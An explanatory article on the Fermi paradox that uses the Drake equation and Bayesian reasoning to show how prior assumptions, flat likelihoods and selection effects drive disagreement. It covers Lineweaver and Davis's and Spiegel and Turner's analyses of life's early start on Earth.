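# How prior assumptions shape answers to the Fermi paradox, and why astronomers disagree

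## What is the Fermi paradox, and how does Bayes' theorem apply to it?

The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the expectation that other technological civilisations exist in the Milky Way and the absence of any confirmed sign of one. The Galaxy has about 300 billion stars, planets are common around them, and the average rocky planet is billions of years older than the Earth. Yet astronomers have found no signals, visitors or visible structures from another civilisation. They often call this absence the Great Silence, or the silence.

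### From a question to an argument

The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was having lunch with his colleagues Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico when he asked, more or less out of nowhere, where everybody was. According to Teller and York, the whole table understood that he meant extraterrestrials. Fermi published nothing on the subject and died in 1954, so the evidence is what the others remembered. *Where Is Everybody?*, a 1985 Los Alamos report by Jones, printed letters from all three. Konopinski recalled talk of a *New Yorker* cartoon about flying saucers, which appeared in May 1950 and puts the lunch in that summer. According to York, Fermi went on to estimate the probability of Earth-like planets, of life on such planets, and of humans given life, as well as the likely duration of high technology. He concluded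 that we "ought to have been visited long ago and many times over".

The question became a published argument in 1975, when the astrophysicist Michael Hart reasoned that any civilisations elsewhere would by now have settled the whole Galaxy, and that since they are not here, they do not exist. David Viewing described the same tension that year and called it a paradox, but left open that others might exist. Crawford (2026) sets out the modern version of the reasoning in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*. Planets are common, and the laws of physics and chemistry are the same everywhere. Those laws permit life, because life arose on Earth, and it arose early. Technology then took about four billion years to appear here, which might suggest that it is rare. But the average age of rocky planets in the Galaxy is about seven billion years, so if Earth's timetable is typical,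 civilisations elsewhere should have a head start of some 2.5 billion years on average, yet nobody has seen any.

Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, disputes both parts of the name. The earliest printed use of the phrase he found was in a 1977 paper that gave Hart's answer to it. He holds that Fermi doubted the feasibility of interstellar travel and never doubted that extraterrestrials exist. He also holds that Hart's argument is a *reductio ad absurdum*, not a paradox. Hart assumes that extraterrestrial civilisations exist, derives that they should be here, and rejects the assumption because they are not. The argument works only if every other premise also holds, including that interstellar travel is feasible and that a settled Galaxy would stay settled for millions of years.

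Gray's historical argument is weaker than his logical one. His evidence that Fermi doubted travel comes from York's letter, but York told Jones that he was "much hazier" about those remarks and that Jones should probably discount them. Gray's extract omits that warning, along with the calculation that York recalled without any such reservation. Against Gray's logic, Ćirković (2016) argues in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* that the problem is the same under any name, that it concerns every kind of detectable trace and not only visits, and that many paradoxes in physics, such as Olbers' paradox about why the night sky is dark, are not strict contradictions either. The two positions are closer than they seem, because if the premises are uncertain, the silence can only make some combinations of them less probable, not contradict them outright, and how much less probable has to be calculated.

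### The Drake equation

The usual starting point for that calculation resembles the one York remembered. Frank Drake, a radio astronomer, had carried out the first search for radio signals from other civilisations in 1960, and the following year he had to set the agenda for a small meeting on the subject at Green Bank, West Virginia. Drake (2010) recalls listing what the participants would need to know and then noticing that the items, multiplied together, gave the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy:

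$$N = R_*\, f_p\, n_e\, f_l\, f_i\, f_c\, L$$

| Factor | Meaning | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| $R_*$ | Stars formed in the Milky Way per year | Known to within a factor of a few |
| $f_p$ | Fraction of stars with planets | Close to 1 |
| $n_e$ | Planets per planetary system with an environment suitable for life | Partly measured; estimates differ more than tenfold |
| $f_l$ | Fraction of suitable planets on which life arises | A guess |
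| $f_i$ | Fraction of planets with life on which intelligence evolves | A guess |
| $f_c$ | Fraction of intelligent species that produce detectable signs of themselves | A guess |
| $L$ | Average number of years for which a civilisation stays detectable | A guess |

The Drake equation multiplies a rate by a duration. The SETI Institute's *SETI 101*, an introduction to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), compares this to estimating the number of students at a university from the yearly intake and the length of the course. The first six factors give the number of new detectable civilisations per year, and $L$ is how long each one remains detectable. $N$ is an average, so it can be a fraction. An $N$ of 0.01 means that a galaxy like ours would contain no detectable civilisation most of the time.

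Astronomers have made real progress on the first factors in the Drake equation. For star formation, Neilson (2026), in *Indigenizing the Drake Equation*, gives about two solar masses of new stars a year. *Gravitational Binding and Star Formation in Molecular Clouds of the Milky Way* (2025) gives 1.5 ± 0.5, and *A census of OB stars within 1 kpc* (2025), which extrapolates from hot young stars near the Sun, gives 0.67. These estimates differ by about a factor of three. The number of new stars a year is somewhat higher than the number of solar masses, since most stars are less massive than the Sun. For the fraction of stars with planets, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, report that different methods are converging on a value near 1.

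The third factor is harder to estimate. The closest quantity astronomers can measure is the number of rocky planets per Sun-like star in the habitable zone, the range of orbits where a planet with an Earth-like atmosphere could keep liquid water on its surface. NASA launched the Kepler space telescope in 2009 to measure this number. The Kepler team's final estimate was between 0.37 and 0.60 such planets per star, using a conservative definition of the zone. But *Why Estimating $\eta_\oplus$ is Difficult* (Bryson, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2025) found that different groups' estimates, all from Kepler data, vary by more than a factor of ten.

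The estimates differ partly because of definitions and partly because of the telescope's limits. Kepler detected planets by the slight dimming as they crossed their stars, and the team required three crossings. With 1,420 days of observation, this ruled out any planet with a year longer than 710 days, and small planets on orbits like the Earth's were barely detectable. Researchers therefore have to extrapolate from larger planets on tighter orbits. Fernandes, Johnson and colleagues (2025) note in *Are We There Yet?* that adding or removing a single candidate planet can change the answer by a factor of two or three, and they see little sign that estimates have converged since 2019. The catalogues still contain no true twin of the Earth around a Sun-like star, according to *Reassessment of Planetary Parameters and Statistical Validation of 187 Kepler Habitable-Zone* (2026). Even a perfect count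 would not settle $n_e$, because a rocky planet in the right orbit may still lack water or an atmosphere.

Still, an error of a factor of ten or so is small beside the uncertainty in the remaining factors. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, count only three of the seven factors as observable. According to Neilson, we can say only that $f_l$ is greater than zero. The same holds for the factors for intelligence and technology, since Earth is the only known example of all three. Humanity has been detectable by radio for less than a century, and nobody knows how long that will continue. Sandberg and his co-authors let $L$ range from 50 years to ten billion.

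Using their best guesses, the participants at Green Bank found that the first six factors multiplied to about 1, which made $N$ roughly equal to $L$. If civilisations last a thousand years, the Galaxy would then contain about a thousand of them now. If life arises on only one suitable planet in a million, rather than on nearly all of them, that estimate falls from a thousand to a thousandth. No observation so far excludes either value.

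### Bayes' theorem in its odds form

Bayes' theorem is the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence. It needs two inputs. The *prior* is the set of probabilities a person gives to the possible answers before taking a particular piece of evidence into account. The *likelihood* is the probability of that evidence if a given answer is true. The theorem combines them into the *posterior*, the probabilities after the evidence. For a hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$,

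$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

where the upright bar means "given". The awkward term is $P(E)$, the overall probability of the evidence, which requires an average over every possible hypothesis. When the aim is to compare two hypotheses, it drops out. Write the formula once for each, divide one by the other, and $P(E)$ cancels:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

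This is the odds form of Bayes' theorem. The fraction on the left is the posterior odds, and the last fraction is the prior odds. The fraction between them is the *Bayes factor*, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. A Bayes factor of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however striking the evidence may look. The further it is from 1 in either direction, the more the odds change.

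In a simplified example, the Milky Way is either "crowded", with many civilisations, or "empty" except for us. If it is crowded, we would probably have seen some sign of the others by now; suppose the probability of silence, meaning no sign at all, is 0.01. If it is empty, silence is certain, so its probability is 1. The Bayes factor for crowded against empty is 0.01 divided by 1, or 1 to 100.

An optimistic astronomer, who thinks life and intelligence follow almost automatically on a suitable planet, might start at 99% for "crowded". An agnostic one, who thinks the origin of life might just as well be a freak event, might start at 50%. The optimist's prior odds are 99 to 1. Multiplying them by the Bayes factor of 1/100 gives 99 to 100, a probability of 99/199, or 49.7%. The agnostic's odds start at 1 to 1 and become 1 to 100, a probability of 1/101, or just under 1%.

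The optimist and the agnostic reach such different answers because they start with different proportions of crowded and empty galaxies. If 10,000 galaxies matched the optimist's expectations, 9,900 would be crowded and 100 empty. One in a hundred crowded galaxies is silent, as is every empty one, so there would be 99 silent crowded galaxies and 100 silent empty ones. An observer who detects nothing would have about an even chance of being in a crowded galaxy. With the agnostic's proportions, 5,000 of each, there would be 50 silent crowded galaxies and 5,000 silent empty ones, and the chance would be about 1%.

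Neither astronomer has made a mistake. They used the same evidence, likelihoods and rule, but they started from different priors, so one ends up undecided while the other is almost sure that we are alone. The agnostic's final 1% is the probability of a crowded galaxy given silence. It nearly matches the probability of silence given a crowded galaxy, also 1%, only because the agnostic's prior odds were even. A person who began at 99.99% for "crowded" would still be at 99% after the same evidence.

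The 0.01 is invented, and people can disagree about it too. Gray points out that radio searches have been brief and have covered only a small part of the spectrum. On that view, even a crowded galaxy might well look silent to us so far. If the probability of silence in a crowded galaxy is 0.5, the optimist's confidence that the galaxy is crowded drops only from 99% to 98%, and the agnostic's from 50% to 33%.

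### Why very small probabilities need a logarithmic scale

The example has two hypotheses, but the real question has a continuous range of them, because the unknown factors in the Drake equation could take any value from near 1 down to something extremely small. If the chance of a detectable civilisation around a given star is one in a billion ($10^{-9}$), the Galaxy, with 300 billion stars, should have about 300 of them. If the chance is one in a trillion ($10^{-12}$), the expected number is 0.3, and the chance that there are none is about 74%. The two per-star chances are nearly indistinguishable on a linear scale from 0 to 1, but they are three steps apart on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a factor of ten.

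A logarithmic scale also simplifies the arithmetic, because multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms. The threefold disagreement about star formation moves the logarithm of $N$ by about half a step. The biological factors can move it much further. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, describe ranges that can span tens of orders of magnitude. Odds work the same way. The silence lowered both astronomers' odds by two steps, the optimist's from about 100 to 1 to about even and the agnostic's from even to 1 in 100, so they are as far apart on this scale as they were before the evidence.

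The effect of a prior also depends on the scale over which it is spread. Sandberg and his co-authors, and later Baak and Snoek, place $f_i$, the fraction of living planets on which intelligence evolves, between 0.001 and 1. They use a *log-uniform prior*, which gives equal probability to each order of magnitude, so 0.001–0.01, 0.01–0.1 and 0.1–1 each get a third. A prior spread evenly over the ordinary scale would put 90% of the probability above 0.1 and less than 1% below 0.01. Both are *diffuse priors*, meaning priors spread widely over the possible values to express ignorance, but the log-uniform prior gives a probability more than thirty times higher that intelligence arises on fewer than one living planet in a hundred.

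## Why does so little of the answer come from the data?

In most sciences, two researchers can start with very different priors and, after enough measurements, reach nearly the same posteriors. Statisticians then say that the data have washed out the prior. This did not happen to the optimistic and the agnostic astronomer, whose odds were as far apart after the silence as before it. The reason is the kind of evidence they had, as a comparison with coin tossing shows.

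### How evidence washes out a prior

Suppose two people want to know the probability $p$ that a bent coin lands heads. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an online economics course, follows a sceptic and an optimist whose priors come from the Beta family, a standard choice for an unknown probability. A person with a Beta($a$, $b$) prior reasons roughly as if they had already seen $a$ heads and $b$ tails. After $k$ heads in $n$ real tosses, their estimate of $p$ (the average of their posterior) is

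$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}$$

The sceptic has a Beta(1, 8) prior and the optimist a Beta(8, 1) prior. If 65% of the tosses land heads, their estimates change as follows:

| Tosses | Heads | Sceptic's estimate | Optimist's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.111 | 0.889 |
| 20 | 13 | 0.483 | 0.724 |
| 100 | 65 | 0.606 | 0.670 |
| 1,000 | 650 | 0.645 | 0.652 |

The gap between the two estimates after $n$ tosses is always $7/(n+9)$. Each person starts with nine imaginary tosses, and the real ones soon outnumber them. After 1,000 tosses the estimates differ by less than one percentage point. The two people still disagree on finer questions, such as whether $p$ is below 0.65. The sceptic thinks the probability of this is about 62%, and the optimist about 44%.

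The statistician Leonard Savage explained why the exact prior often matters little in a 1959 lecture, printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962). In his example, a person weighs a potato on a balance whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 gram, and the balance reads 174.3 grams. The person's posterior is then very close to a bell curve centred on 174.3 grams with the same standard deviation, provided that their prior is nearly constant within about 5 grams of the reading and is not enormously higher anywhere else. Most people's priors would meet both conditions, since hardly anyone has a view on whether a potato weighs 172 or 176 grams. A person who weighed what is probably the same potato yesterday, and got a reading 5 grams away, would fail the second condition. Savage called this "precise measurement", and statisticians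 now usually call it stable estimation.

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general result, the merging-of-opinions theorem. If two people watch the same endless stream of data, and neither gives probability zero to anything the other considers possible, each is certain that their largest disagreement about any future event will shrink to zero. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, restates this as agreement among all rational people who are "not too opinionated". In QuantEcon's example of two people who are too opinionated, one is certain that $p$ is 0.30 and the other that it is 0.75. No number of tosses will change either person's mind, because Bayes' theorem cannot raise a probability from zero.

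The theorem puts no limit on how long convergence takes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* notes that two people's certainty that their opinions will merge does not guarantee that they will, and that merging may take too long to be useful. Savage also warned that convergence is not uniform. However much evidence has accumulated, some priors would still lead to a very different conclusion.

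The sceptic's and the optimist's beliefs converge especially slowly when the event in question is rare. QuantEcon simulated 80 coins, drawing each coin's $p$ from the sceptic's prior. After 2,000 tosses, the probabilities the two assigned to some event still differed by 0.30 or more for roughly a third of the coins. The five coins with the slowest convergence all had a $p$ below 0.004. The optimist's prior gives such values almost no weight, so it takes a great many tosses to change the optimist's beliefs.

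The extreme case is a coin that never lands heads. After $n$ tails in a row, the sceptic's estimate is $1/(n+9)$ and the optimist's is $8/(n+9)$. The difference between them approaches zero as $n$ grows, but the optimist's estimate is always eight times the sceptic's, so the gap stays constant on a logarithmic scale. If $p$ were the chance that a habitable planet produces a civilisation, their estimates of the expected number of civilisations in the Galaxy would also always differ by a factor of eight.

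### What happens where the likelihood is flat

Priors survive wherever the evidence is equally probable under all the values in dispute. Suppose the evidence $E$ has the same probability, $c$, for every value of $p$ in some range. Within that range, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(p \mid E) = \frac{c}{P(E)} \times P(p)$$

Neither $c$ nor $P(E)$ depends on which value in the range is true, so the posterior within the range is the prior multiplied by the constant $c/P(E)$. The Bayes factor between any two values in the range is therefore 1, and a value that was ten times as probable as another before the evidence is still ten times as probable afterwards.

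A likelihood can be flat even when data are plentiful. Savage imagined 200 measurements from a double exponential distribution, in which the probability density falls off exponentially with distance from an unknown centre. By bad luck, 100 measurements fall below −1 and the other 100 above +1. For this distribution, the likelihood of a proposed centre depends only on the sum of its distances from all the measurements. Moving the proposed centre from 0 to 0.5 lengthens 100 of those distances by half a unit and shortens the other 100 by the same amount, so the sum stays the same. This is true of any move between −1 and +1, so the likelihood is constant across that interval. The measurements are strong evidence that the centre lies in the interval, but a person's beliefs about where in the interval it lies depend entirely on their prior.

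If civilisations are very rare, a search that finds none gives little information about how rare they are. Suppose astronomers thoroughly checked 1,000 habitable planets and found no civilisations. If each planet has a probability $p$ of hosting one, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{1000}$. When $p$ is 0.01, this is about 0.00004, so the survey practically rules that value out. But it is 0.999 when $p$ is $10^{-6}$ and 0.9999999 when $p$ is $10^{-10}$. The likelihood is nearly flat in this range, and the Bayes factor between the two values is only 1.001. With ten billion habitable planets in the Galaxy, those values imply 10,000 civilisations and one, respectively. Distinguishing between them would take a survey of roughly a million planets.

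Spiegel and Turner (2011) modelled *abiogenesis*, the origin of life from non-living matter, in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*. They found that the likelihood is flat at very high and very low rates of abiogenesis, so the posterior keeps the shape of the prior there.

### An example in which only the lower bound changes

Suppose the Galaxy has $10^{10}$ habitable planets, each with probability $p$ of producing a civilisation. The expected number of civilisations is $10^{10} \times p$, which is less than one if $p$ is below $10^{-10}$. An astronomer who does not know even the order of magnitude of $p$ uses a log-uniform prior from $10^{-L}$ to 1, which covers $L$ orders of magnitude.

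Suppose also that searches have excluded every value of $p$ above $10^{-4}$, which would mean more than a million civilisations, but could not have detected anything if $p$ were lower. The likelihood of the silence is then 0 above $10^{-4}$ and 1 everywhere below it. The searches remove the top four orders of magnitude and leave $L-4$, each with an equal share of the probability. Of those, $L-10$ lie below $10^{-10}$, so

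$$P(p < 10^{-10} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{L-10}{L-4}$$

| Lower bound of the prior | Chance that $p < 10^{-10}$, before the searches | The same chance, after them | Median expected number of civilisations, after them |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-12}$ ($L=12$) | 17% | 25% | 100 |
| $10^{-20}$ ($L=20$) | 50% | 62.5% | 0.01 |
| $10^{-100}$ ($L=100$) | 90% | 94% | $10^{-42}$ |

The three rows use the same evidence, likelihood and type of prior, and differ only in the smallest value of $p$ that the astronomer was willing to consider. When that minimum is highest, the odds are 3 to 1 that $p$ is above $10^{-10}$, but when it is lowest, the odds are 15 to 1 that $p$ is below $10^{-10}$.

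Writing the result as odds separates the effect of the evidence from that of the prior. If $p$ is below $10^{-10}$, silence is certain. If $p$ is above $10^{-10}$, the prior covers ten orders of magnitude, and in six of them the searches would have found nothing, so the probability of silence is 0.6. The Bayes factor, by which the evidence multiplies the prior odds, is therefore 1/0.6, or about 1.67, for every $L$. The prior odds are 0.2, 1 and 9 in the three rows, so changing the lower bound alone multiplies them by as much as 45.

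Better searches would help with this question. If searches excluded every $p$ above $10^{-7}$, the three answers would rise to 40%, 77% and 97%. If searches excluded everything above $10^{-10}$, all three astronomers would be certain that $p$ lies below it. They would still disagree about how far below, because a silent Galaxy is almost equally probable whether $p$ is $10^{-12}$ or $10^{-90}$. Savage compared this kind of inference to judging a danger from a perfect safety record, which can support an upper limit on the danger but not a precise estimate.

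The physicist Max Tegmark used essentially this argument in a 2014 book to conclude that we are probably alone in the observable universe. Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, restates it for the roughly $10^{21}$ rocky planets within view. We should expect other intelligent life on them only if $p$ is above about $10^{-21}$. Nothing we know stops a log-uniform prior from extending down to $10^{-100}$ or further, so only a small share of the probability lies above that threshold. The share is 21% with a lower bound of $10^{-100}$, but it would be 70% with a bound of $10^{-30}$, which would reverse Tegmark's conclusion.

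Lacki objects that the argument leaves the lower bound undefined. Spiegel and Turner had the same problem with abiogenesis. As they lowered the minimum of their log-uniform prior, the rate that abiogenesis exceeded with 95% confidence fell without limit. Such tiny probabilities can't be dismissed as absurd. Lacki points out that if intelligence requires 100 independent conditions, each with an even chance of being met, its probability is already about $10^{-30}$. Whether any particular bound can be justified is a separate problem.

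### Why one inhabited planet is not enough

The example gave the Earth no weight as evidence, although it is the one planet where we know the outcome. In *Beyond Mediocrity*, Balbi and Lingam (2023) use an urn of red and white balls in unknown proportion to explain why this may be right. If someone draws one ball at random and it is white, white balls are probably common. But suppose you are asleep while someone draws ball after ball, and they wake you only when a white one appears. You will see a white ball whatever the proportion, provided the urn contains at least one. Our position is like the sleeper's, since nobody could find themselves on a planet where life had never arisen. This is a *selection effect*, a bias that occurs because only some possible situations contain observers.

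The sleeper does learn that the urn was not entirely red. Balbi and Lingam calculate how much we can infer about $p$, the probability of life arising on a habitable planet, from the equivalent fact that life arose at least once. If there are $N_H$ habitable planets, the probability that life arises on at least one of them is $1-(1-p)^{N_H}$. This is close to 1 for every $p$ well above $1/N_H$, so the likelihood is flat there too. They use three priors, all cut off at $10^{-15}$. One is uniform in $p$, which favours high values, one is log-uniform, and one is proportional to $1/p^2$, which strongly favours low values. The table gives the value that $p$ exceeds with 95% probability.

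| | Uniform prior | Log-uniform prior | Prior proportional to $1/p^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 0.049 | $5.4 \times 10^{-15}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{-15}$ |
| After it, with 10 habitable planets | 0.11 | 0.015 | $5.1 \times 10^{-15}$ |
| After it, with 10 million | 0.049 | $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-15}$ |

If the Galaxy has ten million habitable planets, the existence of life on Earth barely changes the optimistic and pessimistic limits, which remain 13 orders of magnitude apart. The log-uniform limit rises greatly, but only to about one in ten million, roughly enough for the Galaxy to contain one inhabited planet.

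That rise could matter a lot in the three-astronomer example. If we again use the probability that the Galaxy produces at least one civilisation as the likelihood, it penalises every $p$ below $10^{-10}$. The chance that $p$ is that low then falls to about 5.5% for all three astronomers, and the lower bound hardly matters. But this assumes that observers could have arisen only in the Milky Way. If the universe is large enough, somebody will exist somewhere for any $p$ above zero, and will find themselves in a galaxy with at least one civilisation. Our existence then has a likelihood of 1 for every such $p$, and the original answers of 25%, 62.5% and 94% stand.

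Astronomers with different priors would come to agree only after seeing the outcomes of many trials, and most of the new data they collect are of a different kind. Repeating a survey at the same sensitivity multiplies one flat likelihood by another, which gives another flat likelihood. Closer study of our own planet has similar limits. Lacki notes that the existence of only one technological species on Earth fits a probability of 0.01, $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-100}$ about equally well.

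Finding more habitable planets does not raise the estimate of $p$ either. In Balbi and Lingam's calculation, it lowers the log-uniform limit from 0.015 with ten habitable planets to one in ten million with ten million, because with more planets a smaller $p$ is enough to produce one inhabited world. A newly discovered planet adds a trial only when astronomers can tell whether anything lives there.

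## What does the early start of life on Earth show?

The existence of life on Earth is weak evidence about how easily life begins, but how early it appeared might be better evidence. Life seems to have appeared within a few hundred million years of the Earth becoming habitable, although it had billions of years to do so. Intuitively, something that happened so soon after it became possible can't be very improbable.

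This argument bears on $f_l$ in the Drake equation, the fraction of suitable planets on which life arises. Lineweaver and Davis (2002), in *Does the Rapid Appearance of Life on Earth Suggest that Life is Common...*, cite the SETI astronomer Seth Shostak, who speculated from the early start that $f_l$ might be 100%. They also cite Michael Hart, who thought that life required so many improbable steps that $f_l$ must be extremely small. Their own paper was meant to replace such guesses with a calculation. Lineweaver told Physics World that the early start is probably the best data available on life elsewhere, "so it deserves to be squeezed as much as possible".

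### The biogenesis lottery

Lineweaver and Davis compare the origin of life to a daily lottery in which every player has the same unknown chance, $q$, of winning each day. If a player tells us that they won at least once in their first three days, $q$ is probably not tiny. Lineweaver and Davis calculate a 95% probability that it is above 0.16.

Earth differs from that player because only planets where life began can have observers. Lineweaver and Davis therefore consider only players who won within the first 12 days, pick one at random, and learn that this player had won by day three. Because everyone in the group was already known to have won, this is weaker evidence, and the lower limit on $q$ drops to 0.12.

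To apply this to the Earth, they replaced the day with the longest time life could have taken to begin. Giant impacts may have kept the planet sterile for between 100 million and 900 million years after it formed, and carbon isotopes suggested that life existed more than 3.85 billion years ago. From these dates they estimated that life took about 100 million years to appear once conditions allowed it, and 600 million at most. They concluded with 95% confidence that life arises on more than 13% of Earth-like planets over a billion years old.

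In one of their examples, $q$ is now the chance that life begins within 600 million years. If $q$ is 0.3, life has arisen on 93% of such planets by the Earth's present age, and it began in the first 600 million years on 32% of those. If $q$ is 0.03, only 20% have life, but it began that early on 14% of those. An inhabited planet picked at random is therefore 2.3 times as likely to have had an early start if $q$ is 0.3. That is a small Bayes factor for a tenfold difference in $q$, and lowering $q$ further hardly increases it. Even if life is almost impossible, it will have begun that early on about 13% of the few planets that have it, because 600 million years is 13% of the Earth's age.

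### Did life have to start early?

The 13% result depends on the assumption that life on Earth could have started much later and still produced someone to study it. That assumption fails if intelligence takes too many billions of years to evolve. Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, gives an example in which evolution always needs 3.7 billion years to get from the first cells to intelligent life, and the Earth will remain habitable for another 0.9 billion. Life then had to begin between 4.4 and 2.8 billion years ago for intelligent life to evolve here at all. In that case, finding traces of life that are 3.7 billion years old is not surprising, however improbable the origin of life is.

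The physicist Victor Flambaum made this objection soon after the lottery paper appeared, in *Comment on "Does the rapid appearence of life on Earth..."* (2002). He argued that the early start "hardly tells us anything" about the chance of life elsewhere, because there were many crucial steps between the first organisms and humans, and they needed nearly all the time available.

In their reply, *On the Non-observability of Recent Biogenesis* (2003), Lineweaver and Davis agreed that life could not have begun recently but denied that it had to begin quickly. They suggested that if life had taken a billion years longer to begin, we would be here a billion years later, on an Earth 5.6 billion years old. They admitted that this argument did not entirely convince them, so their calculation includes a number $N$, the longest time life could have taken to begin, as a multiple of 600 million years.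 If $N$ is 1, as Flambaum in effect claimed, life had to start early and we can infer nothing from the fact that it did. The 13% figure assumes that $N$ is 2.

Lineweaver and Davis also used a result from the economist Robin Hanson, who had shown that when several very improbable steps all succeed before a deadline, the time left tends to be about as long as each step took. The Earth seems to have about two billion habitable years left, roughly 20 times as long as life took to start, which suggests that the origin of life was one of the easier steps. But given the uncertainties in both numbers, the true ratio could be as low as 2 or as high as several million, and they called the support "marginal".

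### Spiegel and Turner's model

Spiegel and Turner built the selection effect into an explicit likelihood. Their unknown is $\lambda$ (lambda), the average number of times that life would arise per billion years on a planet like the early Earth. They treat abiogenesis as a Poisson process, meaning that its chance per unit of time stays constant for as long as conditions allow it. The probability that life has arisen at least once after $t$ billion years is then

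$$1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

If $\lambda$ is 1, for example, life has a 63% chance of arising within the first billion years.

Two lengths of time matter. Call the time between the Earth becoming habitable and the earliest evidence of life $\Delta t_1$. Call the longest time that life could have taken while still leaving enough time for intelligence $\Delta t_2$. Observers can exist only on planets where life arose within $\Delta t_2$, so the likelihood is the share of *those* planets on which it arose within $\Delta t_1$:

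$$P(\text{early start} \mid \lambda) = \frac{1-e^{-\lambda \Delta t_1}}{1-e^{-\lambda \Delta t_2}}$$

In the case that Spiegel and Turner call "optimistic", the Earth became habitable 0.5 billion years after it formed and had life by 0.7 billion, so $\Delta t_1$ is 0.2. Intelligence needs at least a billion years to evolve, so life could have waited until the Earth was 3.5 billion years old, and $\Delta t_2$ is 3. Their formula then gives these values:

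| $\lambda$ (per billion years) | Planets where life arises in time for observers | Share of those with life in the first 0.2 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 3 in a million | 6.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.3% | 6.7% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 7.6% |
| 1 | 95% | 19% |
| 10 | Nearly all | 86% |
| 100 | Nearly all | Nearly 100% |

The likelihood barely changes with $\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is very large or very small. When $\lambda$ is very large, life begins almost at once everywhere, and an early start is certain. When $\lambda$ is very small, life arises on hardly any planets, and where it does, it is equally likely to arise at any moment in the three billion years. Its chance of arising in the first 0.2 billion is then 0.2/3, or one in 15, whether such planets are one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

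The early start is therefore about 15 times as probable if $\lambda$ is very large as if it is very small, and the ratio cannot exceed about 15 however small $\lambda$ is. The ratio depends heavily on the dates. It would be 300 if life had appeared within ten million years of the Earth becoming habitable, but Spiegel and Turner knew of no direct evidence for such a date. In their "conservative" case, life took 0.8 billion years to appear and had to appear within 0.9 billion, so the ratio is only 1.1.

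They then applied the "optimistic" likelihood to three priors. One is uniform in $\lambda$ from 0 to 1,000. Another is log-uniform from 0.001 to 1,000. The last is uniform in $1/\lambda$, the average waiting time, from a thousandth of a billion years to a thousand billion. All three look like reasonable ways to express ignorance, but they differ enormously on the probability that $\lambda$ is below 1, meaning that life takes more than a billion years on average to begin:

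| Prior | Chance that $\lambda$ is below 1, before the evidence | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform in $\lambda$ | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Log-uniform | 50% | About 12% |
| Uniform in $1/\lambda$ | 99.9% | 99.4% |

The 12% is Spiegel and Turner's own figure; evaluating their formula directly gives about 9%. With either figure, the evidence noticeably changes the confidence of a person who starts with the log-uniform prior, while a person with one of the other priors ends up almost exactly as confident as before. Yet in every row, the evidence raises the odds that $\lambda$ is above 1 by a similar factor, between six and ten. Raising the odds by that much changes a probability of 50% substantially but barely changes one of 0.1% or 99.9%.

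Spiegel and Turner prefer the log-uniform prior because it represents ignorance even of the order of magnitude of $\lambda$. But its lower limit of 0.001 implies that life would arise around at least one star in 200 if every star had one Earth-like planet. Lower limits of $10^{-11}$ and $10^{-22}$ correspond roughly to life arising once in the Galaxy and once in the observable universe. Using these limits in the same formula raises the final chance that $\lambda$ is below 1 from 9% to 24% and 38%, respectively.

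Two of the model's simplifications make the early start look more informative than it is. The model treats intelligence as equally probable whenever life arises within the three billion years. More realistically, a late start leaves evolution less time, so observers would more often find that life on their planet began early, whatever the value of $\lambda$. It also gives every Earth-like planet the same $\lambda$. If the rate varies, observers will mostly live on planets where it is high, so the Earth's rate will be higher than average.

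### Where the 13% came from

Spiegel and Turner concluded that Lineweaver and Davis's result came from the prior, not from the early start of life. Brewer (2008) had already reached the same conclusion in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*. Lineweaver and Davis assumed that $q$ was equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Both critiques describe this assumption as unwitting, which is a little unfair, since Lineweaver and Davis state it in the appendix to the lottery paper and describe it in the summary as "maximum ignorance". But although they tested how the answer changed with $N$, they did not test how it changed with the prior.

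Their calculation is simple enough to repeat. With $N=2$, everyone in the group won within two days, and the chance that a member of it won on the first day is

$$\frac{q}{1-(1-q)^2} = \frac{1}{2-q}$$

This rises from 1/2 when $q$ is close to 0 to 1 when $q$ is 1, so the evidence cannot favour one value over another by more than 2 to 1. The uniform prior alone gives a 95% probability that $q$ is above 0.05, which means a chance of more than 9.75% that life arises within two periods of 600 million years. The evidence raises that lower limit from 9.75% to 13%. With a log-uniform prior on $q$ and a minimum of one in a trillion, the 95% lower limit on $q$ would be about four in a trillion both before and after the evidence.

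A uniform prior on $q$ is a strong assumption, though it looks neutral. Brewer points out that it makes a value between 0.49 and 0.51 exactly as plausible as one between 0 and 0.02, a range that includes every case in which life is rare. Brewer also converts it into a prior on the average waiting time for abiogenesis. The density of that prior falls as the inverse square of the waiting time, so very long waits have almost no probability before any data are considered.

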